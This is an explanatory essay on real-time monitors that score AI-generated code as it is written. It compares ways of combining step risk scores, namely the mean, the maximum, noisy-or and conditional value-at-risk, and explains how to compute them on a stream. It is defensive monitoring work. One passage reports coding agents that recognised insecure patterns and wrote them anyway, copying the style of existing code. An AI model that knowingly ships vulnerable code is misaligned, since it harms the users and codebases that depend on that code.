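# Conditional value-at-risk versus the mean for combining risk scores in real-time monitors of AI-generated code

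## How a monitor judges code while it is being written

A real-time code monitor is a program that checks an AI model's code as the model writes it and can step in before anyone saves or runs the code. It looks for flaws, meaning security weaknesses (such as a web form that passes typed text straight into a database command) and code with a malicious purpose. Monitors usually give each piece of code a risk score and then combine the scores into one number, often by averaging them. One proposed replacement for the average is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst scores.

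Such monitors are needed because AI now writes so much code. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own codebase. People cannot review code as fast as models now produce it, and a model's own knowledge of security is a poor safeguard. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) in projects whose existing code was insecure. The agents identified the defect in at least 64.2% of cases and still wrote the vulnerable pattern. When the researchers asked why, the agents gave the style of the existing code as a main reason.

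### From stream to alarm

A language model produces text one token at a time, each a word or part of one. The monitor must first divide this stream into steps, the units it scores. Code has no obvious boundaries between steps. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier systems often treated each line as a step, which can mean hundreds of steps for one program. It instead prompts the code-writing model to organise its work into functions, and treats each function as a step. Smaller steps allow earlier warnings, but each carries less meaning. For chat text, *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences as steps, because verdicts on single tokens were unstable and required too many calls to the guard model.

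At each step a scorer produces a number from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier. A local score is the risk that the newest step introduces a flaw, given the steps before it. A prefix score is the risk that the whole output is flawed, or will turn out to be, given the prefix, which is all the code produced so far. If step 3 of a script contains a password in plain text and step 4 prints a greeting, a good local score drops back at step 4, while a good prefix score stays high. Both kinds are in use. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) splits code at blank lines and scores each step given the preceding code. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) computes, at every token of a chat response, the probability that the response so far is unsafe.

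An aggregation rule turns the scores so far into one number, the verdict score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the verdict score reaches the alarm threshold. The alarm then stands, even if later steps look harmless. Lenin and colleagues point out that a single threshold on each new score fires on isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful response of three tokens. Their own rule fires on one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. Zhang and colleagues, who aim to pick the best of several candidate programs, describe the plain average over all steps as the typical choice.

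What happens after an alarm depends on the application. It can stop the stream, have the model repair the code, let the output finish and send it to a reviewer, or escalate to a better scorer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this last kind, built to protect Anthropic's chat models. Its first scorer uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a second scorer that uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage can fire often because its alarms only trigger a second check. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

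### False alarms and misses

A monitor's false-alarm rate per output is the share of flawless outputs on which it raises an alarm at any point, and its miss rate is the share of flawed outputs on which it never raises one. The false-alarm definition is strict, since a single alarm in a flawless file of 200 steps makes the whole file count as a false alarm. Yu and colleagues count false alarms this way, and SentGuard's rate is 7.41%.

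Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, monitored AI agents on four sets of tasks and predicted which runs would fail. They set the threshold so that the monitor would fire on roughly 10% of successful runs. It still missed between 7.0% and 43.9% of the failed runs, depending on the set of tasks.

Both rates count an alarm as a success even if it fires after the harmful part has reached the user. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports late alarms separately. On 813 unsafe chat responses, its largest monitor fired in time on 92.6%, late on 2.5% and never on 4.9%.

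### Why an unfinished file is harder to judge

A line that takes a file name from a web request is harmless if the next line checks the name but dangerous if the next line opens the file, and a monitor receives the first line before the next one is written. Ordinary analysis tools also expect complete files with valid syntax. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a whole-file scanner with public security rules on Python samples. The scanner found 78.8% of the vulnerable samples among complete programs and 39.2% among incomplete snippets.

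Designers of scorers have responded in two ways. Some train the scorer to recognise the first prefix that is already unsafe. Such a scorer may pass "To build a bomb, first you must", because it contains nothing harmful yet. Kavumba and colleagues instead train the scorer to predict how safe the finished output will be. For each prefix, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored the 16 results with a safety judge and used the average as the training target. Forecasting allows an earlier alarm, but the forecast depends on which models wrote the continuations, and even a forecast that is right on average can stop an output that would have been safe. Scorers of the first type can also raise the alarm too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and two guard models of this type, trained on token-by-token labels, systematically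 fired before the first marked token.

Waiting for the finished file removes most of this ambiguity, but the drawback depends on whether the code runs in the meantime. If an agent runs each piece as it writes it, a correct verdict at the end comes after the damage. If nothing runs until the file is complete, waiting wastes time and computation, because later steps may build on the flawed one and the model then has to write the whole answer again. A compromise is to use a buffer, as SentGuard does: it holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it, while the model writes the next. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) explains that such a guard fails in operation if it detects a forbidden pattern but releases the piece of text that completes it, even though its verdict was correct.

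### Graded scores and rule scanners

Several kinds of scorer give a graded number. A process reward model is a language model trained to rate partial solutions. The idea comes from mathematical reasoning, where the rating expresses how likely the work so far is to lead to a correct answer. A streaming guard model classifies text as it arrives. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, and a monitor can use the probabilities of these labels as scores. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

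A team that uses a closed model has no access to those activations. Wiryadi instead passes the finished code to a second, open model and probes that one. The test set held 147 real Python vulnerabilities, each paired with its repaired version, of types absent from the probe's training data. Across five reviewer models, the probe scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked for a written yes or no, the same models gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases, so the probe's score contains information that the written answer loses. The signal is still weak, and Wiryadi has not yet turned it into a score with a usable threshold.

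A rule scanner checks code against a list of patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. It gives no graded score, so a single match triggers action however many clean lines surround it. Code Shield, which *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) recommends for use with Meta's Llama models, is an early example. On a hand-labelled sample of 50 completions per programming language, 96% of its detector's alarms were correct, and the detector caught 79% of the insecure code.

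SecReason, which Han and colleagues presented in October 2026, scans code while a reasoning model is still generating it. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually draft the code there. In six such models, between 52.4% and 99.8% of the delivered lines had already appeared word for word in a draft. SecReason parses the draft as tokens arrive and picks out each statement as soon as it is complete. One set of rules checks each statement alone for flaws such as a switched-off certificate check. A second set looks for flaws that span several statements, such as user input that passes through variables into a database query. It scans all the code so far whenever a relevant function or class closes, when a draft ends and when generation ends. When a rule matches, SecReason interrupts the model and inserts a warning that names the weakness, quotes the offending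 code and suggests a fix. The model then continues from the same point. After three interruptions for the same rule, SecReason stops interrupting for that rule.

Han and colleagues first replayed 888 working programs from the six models, 324 of them insecure. SecReason flagged 323 of the insecure programs, when a median of 54% to 82% of the stream was still to come, depending on the model. Scanning took 0.9% of the generation time on average. They then let SecReason intervene on tasks where two of the models had written insecure code, and compared it with a method that issues the same warnings after the answer is complete. The table gives the share of runs that produced working code that passed the security tests.

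| Model and benchmark | No monitor | Warning after completion | SecReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, CWEval | 14.4% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6, SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 4, CWEval | 4.5% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 4, SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

SecReason's lead over late warnings is small, and on Gemma it is not statistically significant. Its token savings are clearer, since late warnings used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. Late warnings also did more harm when they were wrong. When the team deliberately loosened the rules so that they misfired on secure code, the share of broken programs rose by at most 4.0 percentage points under SecReason and by 5.3 to 10.7 points under late warnings.

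The 99.7% detection rate should not be expected on new code, because an AI agent wrote the rules from insecure programs for the same 173 tasks used in the test. When the team built rules from a random half of the tasks, the rules caught 97.0% of the insecure programs in that half and 7.0% in the other. With public rules instead, the share of secure, working code reached only 27.7% on Qwen and 23.2% on Gemma. The table therefore shows what a timely interruption can achieve when the rules are nearly perfect.

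Of the 564 programs that were secure when finished, 70 triggered a rule during the reasoning. In 45 of these, the draft was vulnerable when the rule fired, and the model later repaired it without help. The other 25 matches were spurious. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 12% when judged by the finished program, but about 4% when judged by the draft at the time of the alarm.

### Two files and their averages

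A rule scanner can act on any match and needs no formula for combining numbers. A monitor with graded scores does need one, and a small example shows how much hangs on it. File A has 20 steps. The scorer gives step 8 a score of 0.90 and each of the other 19 steps 0.05. File B also has 20 steps, and every one of them scores 0.10. The means are

- File A: (19 × 0.05 + 0.90) / 20 = 0.0925
- File B: (20 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.10

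The mean ranks B as the riskier file. A monitor that took the mean once, over the finished file, with an alarm threshold of 0.095, would flag B and let A through, including step 8. A monitor that updates the mean after every step would stop B at step 1 and A at step 8, where the mean so far is (7 × 0.05 + 0.90) / 8, or about 0.156. The twelve low-scoring steps that follow bring A's mean below the threshold, to 0.0925. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the same dilution in long prompts to Google's Gemini model, where averaging can hide a small harmful portion. The probes built for that paper pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

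A programmer with time to check only one of the two files would probably open A and start at step 8. But the 0.90 may be a scoring error, and the twenty small risks in B may add up to a large one, so it is unclear which file deserves the alarm and which formula would rank the two correctly.

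## Deciding what the verdict should report

Whether file A or file B deserves the alarm depends on what an alarm should mean. CERT/CC, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point about the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each known vulnerability. It says that anyone who publishes a probability has to state what it is the probability of. A monitor's verdict score needs the same definition. It could report how many of the steps are flawed or whether any of them is, and these two measures can rank the same files differently. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for scorers of mathematical solutions, separates the scorer from the aggregation rule because multiplying the same step scores, taking the lowest or taking the last can each produce a different ranking.

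### What each summary of local scores estimates

Suppose the local scores are calibrated, so that about 5% of the steps that score 0.05 introduce a flaw. Each score is then the probability that its step is flawed, and the sum of a file's scores is the expected number of flawed steps. This holds even when the steps influence one another, because expectations still add. Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives the mean, which estimates the share of steps that are flawed.

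A team can use that share to track how carefully a model writes code. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, applies the same arithmetic to published vulnerabilities. For each of 66,125 vulnerabilities, it estimates the probability that someone has already observed an attack. The probabilities add up to 1,006 expected cases, or 1.5% of the total.

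A team that wants to keep flawed files out of its codebase needs a different number, the chance of at least one flaw. Step t is sound with probability 1 − sₜ. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is the product of these terms, which gives

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The table applies each summary to files A and B and to a third file, C, whose 20 steps all score 0.05.

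| Question | Summary | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of steps is flawed? | Mean | 9.25% | 10% | 5% |
| How many flaws should one expect? | Sum | 1.85 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Is there at least one flaw, if steps are independent? | 1 − product | 96% | 88% | 64% |
| Is there at least one flaw, whatever the dependence? | Maximum to sum (capped at 100%) | 90–100% | 10–100% | 5–100% |

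B ranks first in the top two rows, and A ranks first in the third. Both orders are correct, because B is expected to contain slightly more flaws, but A is more likely to contain at least one.

The last row shows how much the third depends on independence. If the flaws in 100 files like B cluster, so that 10 files are flawed at every step and the other 90 are clean, each step is flawed in 10% of files, as its score predicts, and only 10% of files have a flaw. If the flaws are instead spread evenly across the steps, with exactly two in each file, each step is still flawed in 10% of files, but every file has a flaw. In general, the chance of at least one flaw lies between the highest score and the sum of the scores, capped at 100%. That range is 90% to 100% for file A, so independence hardly matters there, but it is 10% to 100% for file B, so the 88% depends almost entirely on assuming independence.

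The assumption is doubtful for AI-written code. The coding agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* copied insecure patterns from the surrounding code, which suggests that flaws cluster. Clustering pushes the true figure for B below 88%.

The product formula can be exact without independence if each score is the risk of a flaw given that every earlier step is sound. Mell and Spring derive theirs from the chain rule of probability: the chance that all steps are sound is the chance that step 1 is sound, times the chance that step 2 is sound given that step 1 is, and so on. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), which scores the successive claims in a text, also requires that the newest score provide no information about the earlier claims beyond what the earlier scores provide. Code often violates this second condition, because a line that opens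 a file can show that an unchecked file name ten lines earlier was dangerous.

When local scores are calibrated, CVaR estimates the share of flawed steps among the riskiest tenth, or whatever tail fraction the team has chosen. This is narrower than anything in the table, but it is a natural target if a reviewer will read only those steps.

### Why an uneventful file comes out at 64%

Nothing stands out in file C, and most programmers would call its scores low, but the formula gives a 64% chance of a flaw. The arithmetic is right, because if one step in 20 is flawed, a file of 20 steps has one flaw on average, and most such files will have at least one. Small probabilities add up in the same way elsewhere. *What is EPSS?*, a guide from FIRST, the association of security teams behind EPSS, gives the example of 100 vulnerabilities that each have a 5% chance of exploitation. The chance that at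 least one is exploited is 99.4%. Mell and Spring describe a flaw in a WordPress plugin whose EPSS score never exceeded 0.16 in 20 successive periods of up to 30 days. They put the chance of an observed attack at some point in those periods at 70%.

The 0.05 is doubtful. Many scorers return a number like that for any harmless line because it lies near the bottom of their range. If 90% of 20-step files are clean and their steps are independent and equally risky, the average step should score about 0.005, a tenth of what file C gets. Mell and Spring see the same danger in their own metric, which would eventually climb to 1 for every vulnerability if EPSS scores did not fall to almost zero with age. A code scorer that never goes below 0.05 makes the at-least-one formula useless on any file of ordinary length.

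A small audit can show whether the scores or the independence assumption is wrong. Suppose reviewers read 100 files like C, a total of 2,000 steps. If the scores are calibrated, the reviewers should find about 100 flaws. If they find five, the scores are 20 times too high and need recalibrating before anyone multiplies them. If they find about 100 flaws, but all in 30 files, the scores are right on average but the flaws are not independent.

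Dependence also leads to double counting. A scorer that distrusts one variable may give 0.5 to each of three adjacent steps that mention it. The formula combines these into 0.875, although there is only one doubt, worth 0.5. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, studied the problem in audio, where the at-least-one formula is called "noisy-or". They trained speech recognisers on recordings whose labels listed the sounds present but not their times. The recogniser got 40.7% of speech sounds wrong when the pooling rule was the maximum and 91.5% wrong when it was noisy-or. One sound had a score of about 0.02 in each of 130 frames, which noisy-or combined into 0.93, so training did not push the system to learn where the sound was. Training did, however, penalise every frame of a false peak that lasted several frames.

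The result is partly about training, and it does not show that noisy-or is a bad way to combine good scores. In a second experiment, on tagging whole recordings, the two rules performed about equally well (F1 scores of 50.1 for the maximum and 49.6 for noisy-or), but the scores of single frames were still far too small under noisy-or. A team that trains its code scorer through an aggregation rule should expect the same problem and not assume that the resulting local scores are probabilities for single steps.

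### The latest prefix score already contains the earlier ones

Prefix scores need different treatment. Let pₜ be the prefix score after t steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the ratings of process reward models as prefix scores too.

Suppose pₜ is 0.30 because the code has just read a file name from a web request. With probability 0.75 the model will check the name next, and the risk will fall to 0.10. With probability 0.25 it will open the file without checking the name, and the risk will rise to 0.90. The expected next score is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30, the same as the present score. This is true of all perfectly calibrated prefix scores that take the whole prefix into account, because if the next score were expected to be higher, the present one would be too low. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

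Older scores therefore add no information. If the prefix scores run 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.90, the best estimate of the risk is 0.90. The mean, 0.45, mixes it with three estimates that the newest step has made obsolete. The at-least-one formula is even worse, because it treats 20 prefix scores of 0.30 as 20 separate risks and returns 99.9%, although they all describe the same 30% risk.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by using several scorers to pick the best of eight solutions to a problem. Some scorers had learned from forecasts, that is, from how often continuations of a partial solution reached the right answer. For these, the last score picked better solutions than the product or the lowest score. For scorers that had learned from human or AI judgements of each single step, the order reversed.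 (These scores measure correctness, so their product corresponds to the at-least-one formula here and their minimum to the maximum risk.)

The same team found that in four public process reward models, more than 40% of solutions had their worst score on the final step, which states the answer. Despite their name, these models seem to have drifted from judging steps towards judging outcomes. Anyone adopting a ready-made scorer should therefore check which of the two it judges, for example by adding harmless lines after a flawed one and seeing whether the score drops back.

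The martingale property holds for the true probability when the same model writes the rest of the output. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) uses the property to limit how often a filter disturbs safe chat responses, which matters for setting thresholds, but warns that a learned estimate may break it. The property also fails for "already unsafe" scores. A flaw stays in the prefix unless later code repairs it, and new steps can add more, so the chance that the prefix contains one tends to rise as the file grows, but the latest score is still the one to use.

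### When smoothing helps anyway

In practice, a prefix score is the true probability plus an error. If a scorer returns 0.20, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.30 while the model writes four lines of comments, the risk has not changed that much, and averaging neighbouring scores will cancel some of the error. If the scorer reads only the last few hundred lines, old scores can also contain information that the newest one lacks.

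Two tests from research on rational belief show whether a scorer is this noisy. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a line to many pairs of successive beliefs, predicting the change from the earlier belief. For a martingale the slope is zero. A negative slope means that high scores tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which is what random error produces. The other test measures movement, the sum of squared changes in the score. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that a rational observer's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as uncertainty falls, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). For outputs that start at 0.20 and end with a known result, the average movement should be 0.16. Four swings between 0.20 and 0.80 add up to 1.44. One file may do that by chance, but an average well above 0.16 over many files means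 that the scores are moving more than the evidence justifies.

Passing the first test is not enough. A scorer that always returned 0.50 would pass with a slope of zero but be useless. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also found that training language models towards the martingale property did not reliably improve their calibration.

The usual remedy gives recent scores more weight. An exponential moving average with weight 0.5 adds half the new score to half the old average. If scores have been steady at 0.05 and one jumps to 0.90, the average rises to 0.475. It reaches 0.69 if the next score is also 0.90, and falls to 0.26 if the next is back at 0.05. With a threshold of 0.60, a single spike doesn't trigger the monitor, and a lasting rise triggers it one step late. Kramár and colleagues compared probes for Gemini, including one that takes the highest value such an average reaches and another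 that takes the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens. Kavumba and colleagues wait for two unsafe predictions in a row. All three methods preserve a sustained peak, whereas a mean over the whole file gives the first import statement as much weight as the latest line.

Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, treat the scores as noisy evidence about a hidden state, reliable or unreliable. For each new score, they estimate how much more often reliable solutions produce such a score than unreliable ones do, and adjust the running belief by that ratio. On all nine combinations of model and mathematics test set, the resulting probabilities had a lower Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability forecast) than those from a moving average, by between 0.010 and 0.182. In eight of the nine, however, the method was worse than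 the best simple baseline at ranking good solutions above bad ones. Careful smoothing seems to make a score more accurate as a probability, but a monitor that only compares the score with a threshold also needs good ranking, which this method generally did not improve.

### When one step should decide

Some flaws are complete in a single step, such as a password written into the source code or a database query built from untrusted input. Nineteen other clean steps don't make either one safer, so one high score should dominate the verdict, and a rule such as the maximum or the at-least-one formula is appropriate. If the scores are calibrated, an alarm on a score of 0.90 will be wrong one time in ten.

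The password is the simpler example because all the evidence is on the line. Whether the query is safe depends on where its text comes from. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and found none whose flaw could be confirmed from the function alone. In 40% to 47% of cases, the missing information concerned the arguments that other code passes in. A streaming monitor has everything earlier in the file, which helps, but it may lack the other files and any callers the model hasn't written yet.

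**Two distant steps.** Suppose step 4 reads a file name from a web request and step 17 opens that file. A scorer that judges each step alone might give both 0.10, as it would in a harmless program. The safe and dangerous programs then have the same list of scores, so no aggregation rule can tell them apart. A scorer that reads step 17 together with everything before it can give that step 0.90, which reduces this case to the previous one. SecReason's multi-statement rules also link distant steps, but without graded scores.

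Sometimes a flaw depends partly on code outside the file. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a function in the communications library PJSIP that reads a character without checking whether the text has ended. Whether this is dangerous depends on a type definition and a caller elsewhere, so the paper lets the model look up such context when needed. A monitor that cannot do this should give a middling score to a line whose risk depends on missing context.

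An agent may switch off certificate checks in step 5 to get a connection working and restore them in step 12. The local score of step 5 stays high after the repair, and so does the maximum, but a prefix score should fall at step 12. The maximum is right if the agent runs each step as it writes it, because it has already opened an unprotected connection by then, while the prefix score is right if nothing runs until the end, as with the 45 vulnerable drafts that the models repaired in Han and colleagues' test.

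The repair can also be out of sight. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) discusses a Linux function that reserves memory and, when a copy operation fails, returns without releasing it. This looks like a textbook memory leak, but the copy function might release the memory itself when it fails. Only its source code can settle the matter. (The leak was real, and has an entry in the public vulnerability list.)

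**Many weak signs.** Suppose a script lists the user's folders, reads a browser profile, compresses what it finds, encodes the result, contacts an unfamiliar server and deletes its own log. Backup tools do most of these things too, and no single step justifies an alarm. Each step is evidence about whether the script is malicious, so taking the maximum score discards most of the evidence. The mean is no better, because six equally suspicious steps have the same mean as one.

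Here the monitor should accumulate evidence, as Song and colleagues' method does. Suppose that 1% of scripts are malicious and that each of the six signs is three times as common in malicious scripts as in honest ones. If the signs are independent within each group, the odds that a script showing all six is malicious rise from 1:99 to 729:99, a probability of 88%. But signs can occur together, since a program that compresses files usually encodes them as well. If the six signs amount to only two independent ones, the odds are 9:99 and the probability is 8%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that successive scores overlap heavily and that their model ignores this, so a monitor of this type needs testing on real streams before anyone trusts its probabilities.

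The mean is appropriate when the steps are repeated readings of one quantity. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for grading AI agents, averages its step scores and gives more weight to the confident ones. This weighted average is the most precise linear estimate if the errors behave as assumed. For safety-critical tasks where any failed step disqualifies the whole, *AdaRubric* recommends using the worst score instead. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) also builds on the mean, because a biologist labels an image by what has happened to most of its cells. The equivalent for code would be a verdict such as "this file is badly written throughout".

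One error invalidates a mathematical proof, yet *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean step score picked slightly better solutions than the worst step's score did. The researchers still chose the worst step, on principle. Perhaps averaging removed enough scoring error to make up for measuring the wrong thing. That could happen with code too, so choosing a target narrows the set of possible rules but doesn't replace testing them.

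### Probability and severity

All the summaries so far treat every flaw as equally bad. FIRST warns that EPSS scores are not risk scores, because they leave out how exposed a system is and how much harm an attack on it would do. A local score leaves out both factors too.

The simplest correction is to multiply each score by the damage the flaw would cause and add up the results, which gives the expected damage. Suppose step 8 of file A uses an outdated hash function, and an ordinary flaw like this causes 1 unit of damage. One step of file B passes web input to the operating system's command line, where a flaw would cause 50 units. The expected damage is 1.85 units for A and 19 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 6.9 units for B. B is now clearly the more urgent file, and one step with a score of only 0.10 accounts for most of the difference. Neither the maximum nor CVaR would single out that step from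 the raw scores, because every step in B has the same score.

Adding the weighted scores assumes that the damage from each flaw adds up. If one break-in exposes the whole system, a second way in does little extra damage, and it is better to report the chance of at least one severe flaw. That chance must be calculated from probabilities, not weighted scores, which can be values such as 5. Scorers that blend probability and severity from the start cause a similar problem. When a judge rates harm from 0 to 1 and the scorer learns the average rating, 0.30 can mean a 30% chance of disaster or certain but mild harm.

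It is safer to have the scorer report the type of flaw along with its probability, and to keep a separate verdict for each severity level. The monitor can then stop the stream at a 10% chance of a command-line injection and leave a 90% chance of an outdated hash function for the next code review.

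## Computing the mean, the maximum and CVaR on a stream of scores

Once a team has decided what the verdict should measure, it needs a formula the monitor can run after every step. CVaR lies between the mean and the maximum. It takes more care to compute than either because some common shortcuts give a wrong answer for file A and no answer for file B.

### VaR, CVaR and the split step

With a tail fraction q of 10%, VaR is the lowest value v for which at least 90% of the scores are v or less. In file A, 19 of the 20 steps score 0.05, so VaR is 0.05. In file B it is 0.10. VaR therefore ranks B above A, and A's VaR would stay at 0.05 even if step 8 scored 1.00. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that ignoring extreme values helps when the estimates of those values are poor. When VaR is used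 to judge a finished 20-step file, neither a single scoring error nor a single flawed step can cause an alarm.

CVaR is the average of the worst fraction q of the scores. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and call them s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎ and so on. If there are n steps so far, the tail contains qn of them, which need not be a whole number. If k is the whole part of qn, then

CVaR = [s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎ + (qn − k) × s₍ₖ₊₁₎] / (qn)

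The tail of a 20-step file contains two steps, so CVaR is

- File A: (0.90 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475
- File B: (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10

CVaR puts A far ahead, whereas the mean puts B slightly ahead.

After 15 steps of file A, the tail contains 1.5 steps. The formula counts the highest score in full and the next one by half, which gives (0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 1.5, or about 0.617. This way of counting part of a step comes from *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002). The paper defines CVaR for values with any probabilities, so the formula also works if steps have unequal weights, for example in proportion to their length.

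Many descriptions use a simpler definition of CVaR, the average of the values at or beyond VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, but a list of scores is discrete. In file A, VaR is 0.05 and no score is lower, so the average of the scores at or above VaR is the plain mean, 0.0925. The average of the scores strictly above VaR is the maximum, 0.90. In file B no score is strictly above VaR, so a program that computes this second average divides by zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the two versions lower and upper CVaR, and show that CVaR itself is a weighted average of VaR and upper CVaR. For file A the weights are equal, so CVaR is 0.475, halfway between 0.05 and 0.90.

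Another shortcut, rounding the tail to a whole number of steps, can make the verdict jump. If a program rounds down, file A's verdict stays at 0.90 through step 19 and drops to 0.475 at step 20. With the exact formula, it is already 0.497 at step 19, so it barely changes at step 20. Exact CVaR is also steady when q changes slightly. In a 20-step file with one score of 0.90, one of 0.60 and 18 of 0.05, lowering q from 10% to 9.9% raises VaR from 0.05 to 0.60 but CVaR only from 0.750 to 0.752.

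### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave another way to reach the same number in 2000. For a list of scores it is

CVaR = the minimum over z of { z + [max(0, s₁ − z) + … + max(0, sₙ − z)] / (qn) }

For file A, the expression in braces is 0.925 at z = 0, 0.475 at z = 0.05, 0.70 at z = 0.50 and 0.90 at z = 0.90. The minimum, 0.475, occurs at the VaR, z = 0.05.

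Raising z by 0.01 raises the first term by 0.01 and lowers the sum by 0.01 for each score above z. The formula divides that sum by qn, so the total falls while more than qn scores lie above z and rises once fewer do. The minimum is therefore at the edge of the tail, where the expression equals the score at the edge plus the average amount by which the tail exceeds it. The original paper covered only continuous distributions, but the 2002 paper proved the formula for discrete ones too, such as a list of scores.

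Investors can use the formula to choose a portfolio by minimising over the holdings and z together, without working out VaR for each candidate. If losses are linear in the holdings, standard linear programming solves the problem. A monitor already has its scores, so sorting them is simpler than searching for a minimum.

CVaR is the formula's minimum over z, so the formula's value at any fixed z is an upper bound on CVaR. A monitor can sometimes use this bound to skip the exact calculation. It could fix z at 0.10 and keep a running total of the amounts by which scores exceed 0.10. For the whole of file A this total is 0.80, so CVaR is at most 0.10 + 0.80 / 2 = 0.50. If the alarm threshold is 0.60, the monitor doesn't need the exact value. At step 8 the bound is 1.10, which is above the threshold, so the monitor has to compute the exact value, which is 0.90.

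### From the mean to the maximum

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the mean, VaR and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. For a list of scores, each is computed by sorting the scores and giving each rank a fixed weight. In a 20-step file, the mean gives every rank a weight of 0.05. CVaR at q = 10% gives 0.5 to each of the top two ranks and nothing to the rest. VaR gives all the weight to the third-highest score, and the maximum gives it all to the highest.

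When the tail fraction q is 100%, the tail contains every step, so CVaR is the mean. As q shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the maximum. For file A, CVaR is 0.0925 at q = 100%, 0.135 at 50%, 0.263 at 20%, 0.475 at 10% and 0.90 at 5%. For file B, CVaR is always 0.10, so A ranks above B at any q below 85%.

CVaR equals the maximum even for q above zero if the prefix has at most 1/q steps, because the tail then contains one step or less and the formula returns the highest score. With q = 10%, the two are identical for the first ten steps of every file. A monitor that updates CVaR after each step therefore gives file A a verdict of 0.90 at steps 8, 9 and 10. The verdict later falls to 0.475, but an alarm stands once raised, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.60 still flags the file. If a team's model mostly writes files of ten steps or fewer, replacing the maximum with CVaR at 10% does not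 change most verdicts.

When extreme values are unreliable, Sarykalin and colleagues suggest a mixed CVaR, which combines CVaRs at several tail fractions. An equal mix of q = 100% and q = 10% gives file A a score of (0.0925 + 0.475) / 2, or about 0.284, and file B a score of 0.10.

### Updating CVaR as the code arrives

The mean and the maximum take almost no computation. The monitor stores a sum and a count for the mean, or the highest score so far for the maximum, and updates them when a new score arrives. CVaR takes more computation because its tail grows with the file. With q = 10%, the tail gains one whole step for every ten steps of code, so a score outside the tail now may be inside it later.

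1. Keep the scores in two groups, a top group with the k highest and a second group with the rest. Store S, the sum of the top group.
2. When a score arrives, add 1 to n. If the score is higher than the lowest one in the top group, swap it in and move that lowest score to the second group. Otherwise put the new score in the second group. Update S.
3. If the whole part of qn has increased, move the highest score of the second group into the top group and add it to S.
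4. Return [S + (qn − k) × the highest score in the second group] / (qn).

At step 19 of file A, the top group holds only 0.90, and the verdict is (0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05) / 1.9, or 0.497. At step 20, the new score of 0.05 joins the second group. Since qn is now 2, one score of 0.05 moves into the top group. S becomes 0.95, and the verdict is 0.95 / 2, or 0.475.

If each group is stored in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its highest or lowest element, the time per update grows only with the logarithm of n. The procedure stores every score, but it can store fewer if file length is limited. If no file can exceed 2,000 steps and q is 10%, the tail never contains more than 200 steps, so the monitor can discard any score that falls out of the top 200.

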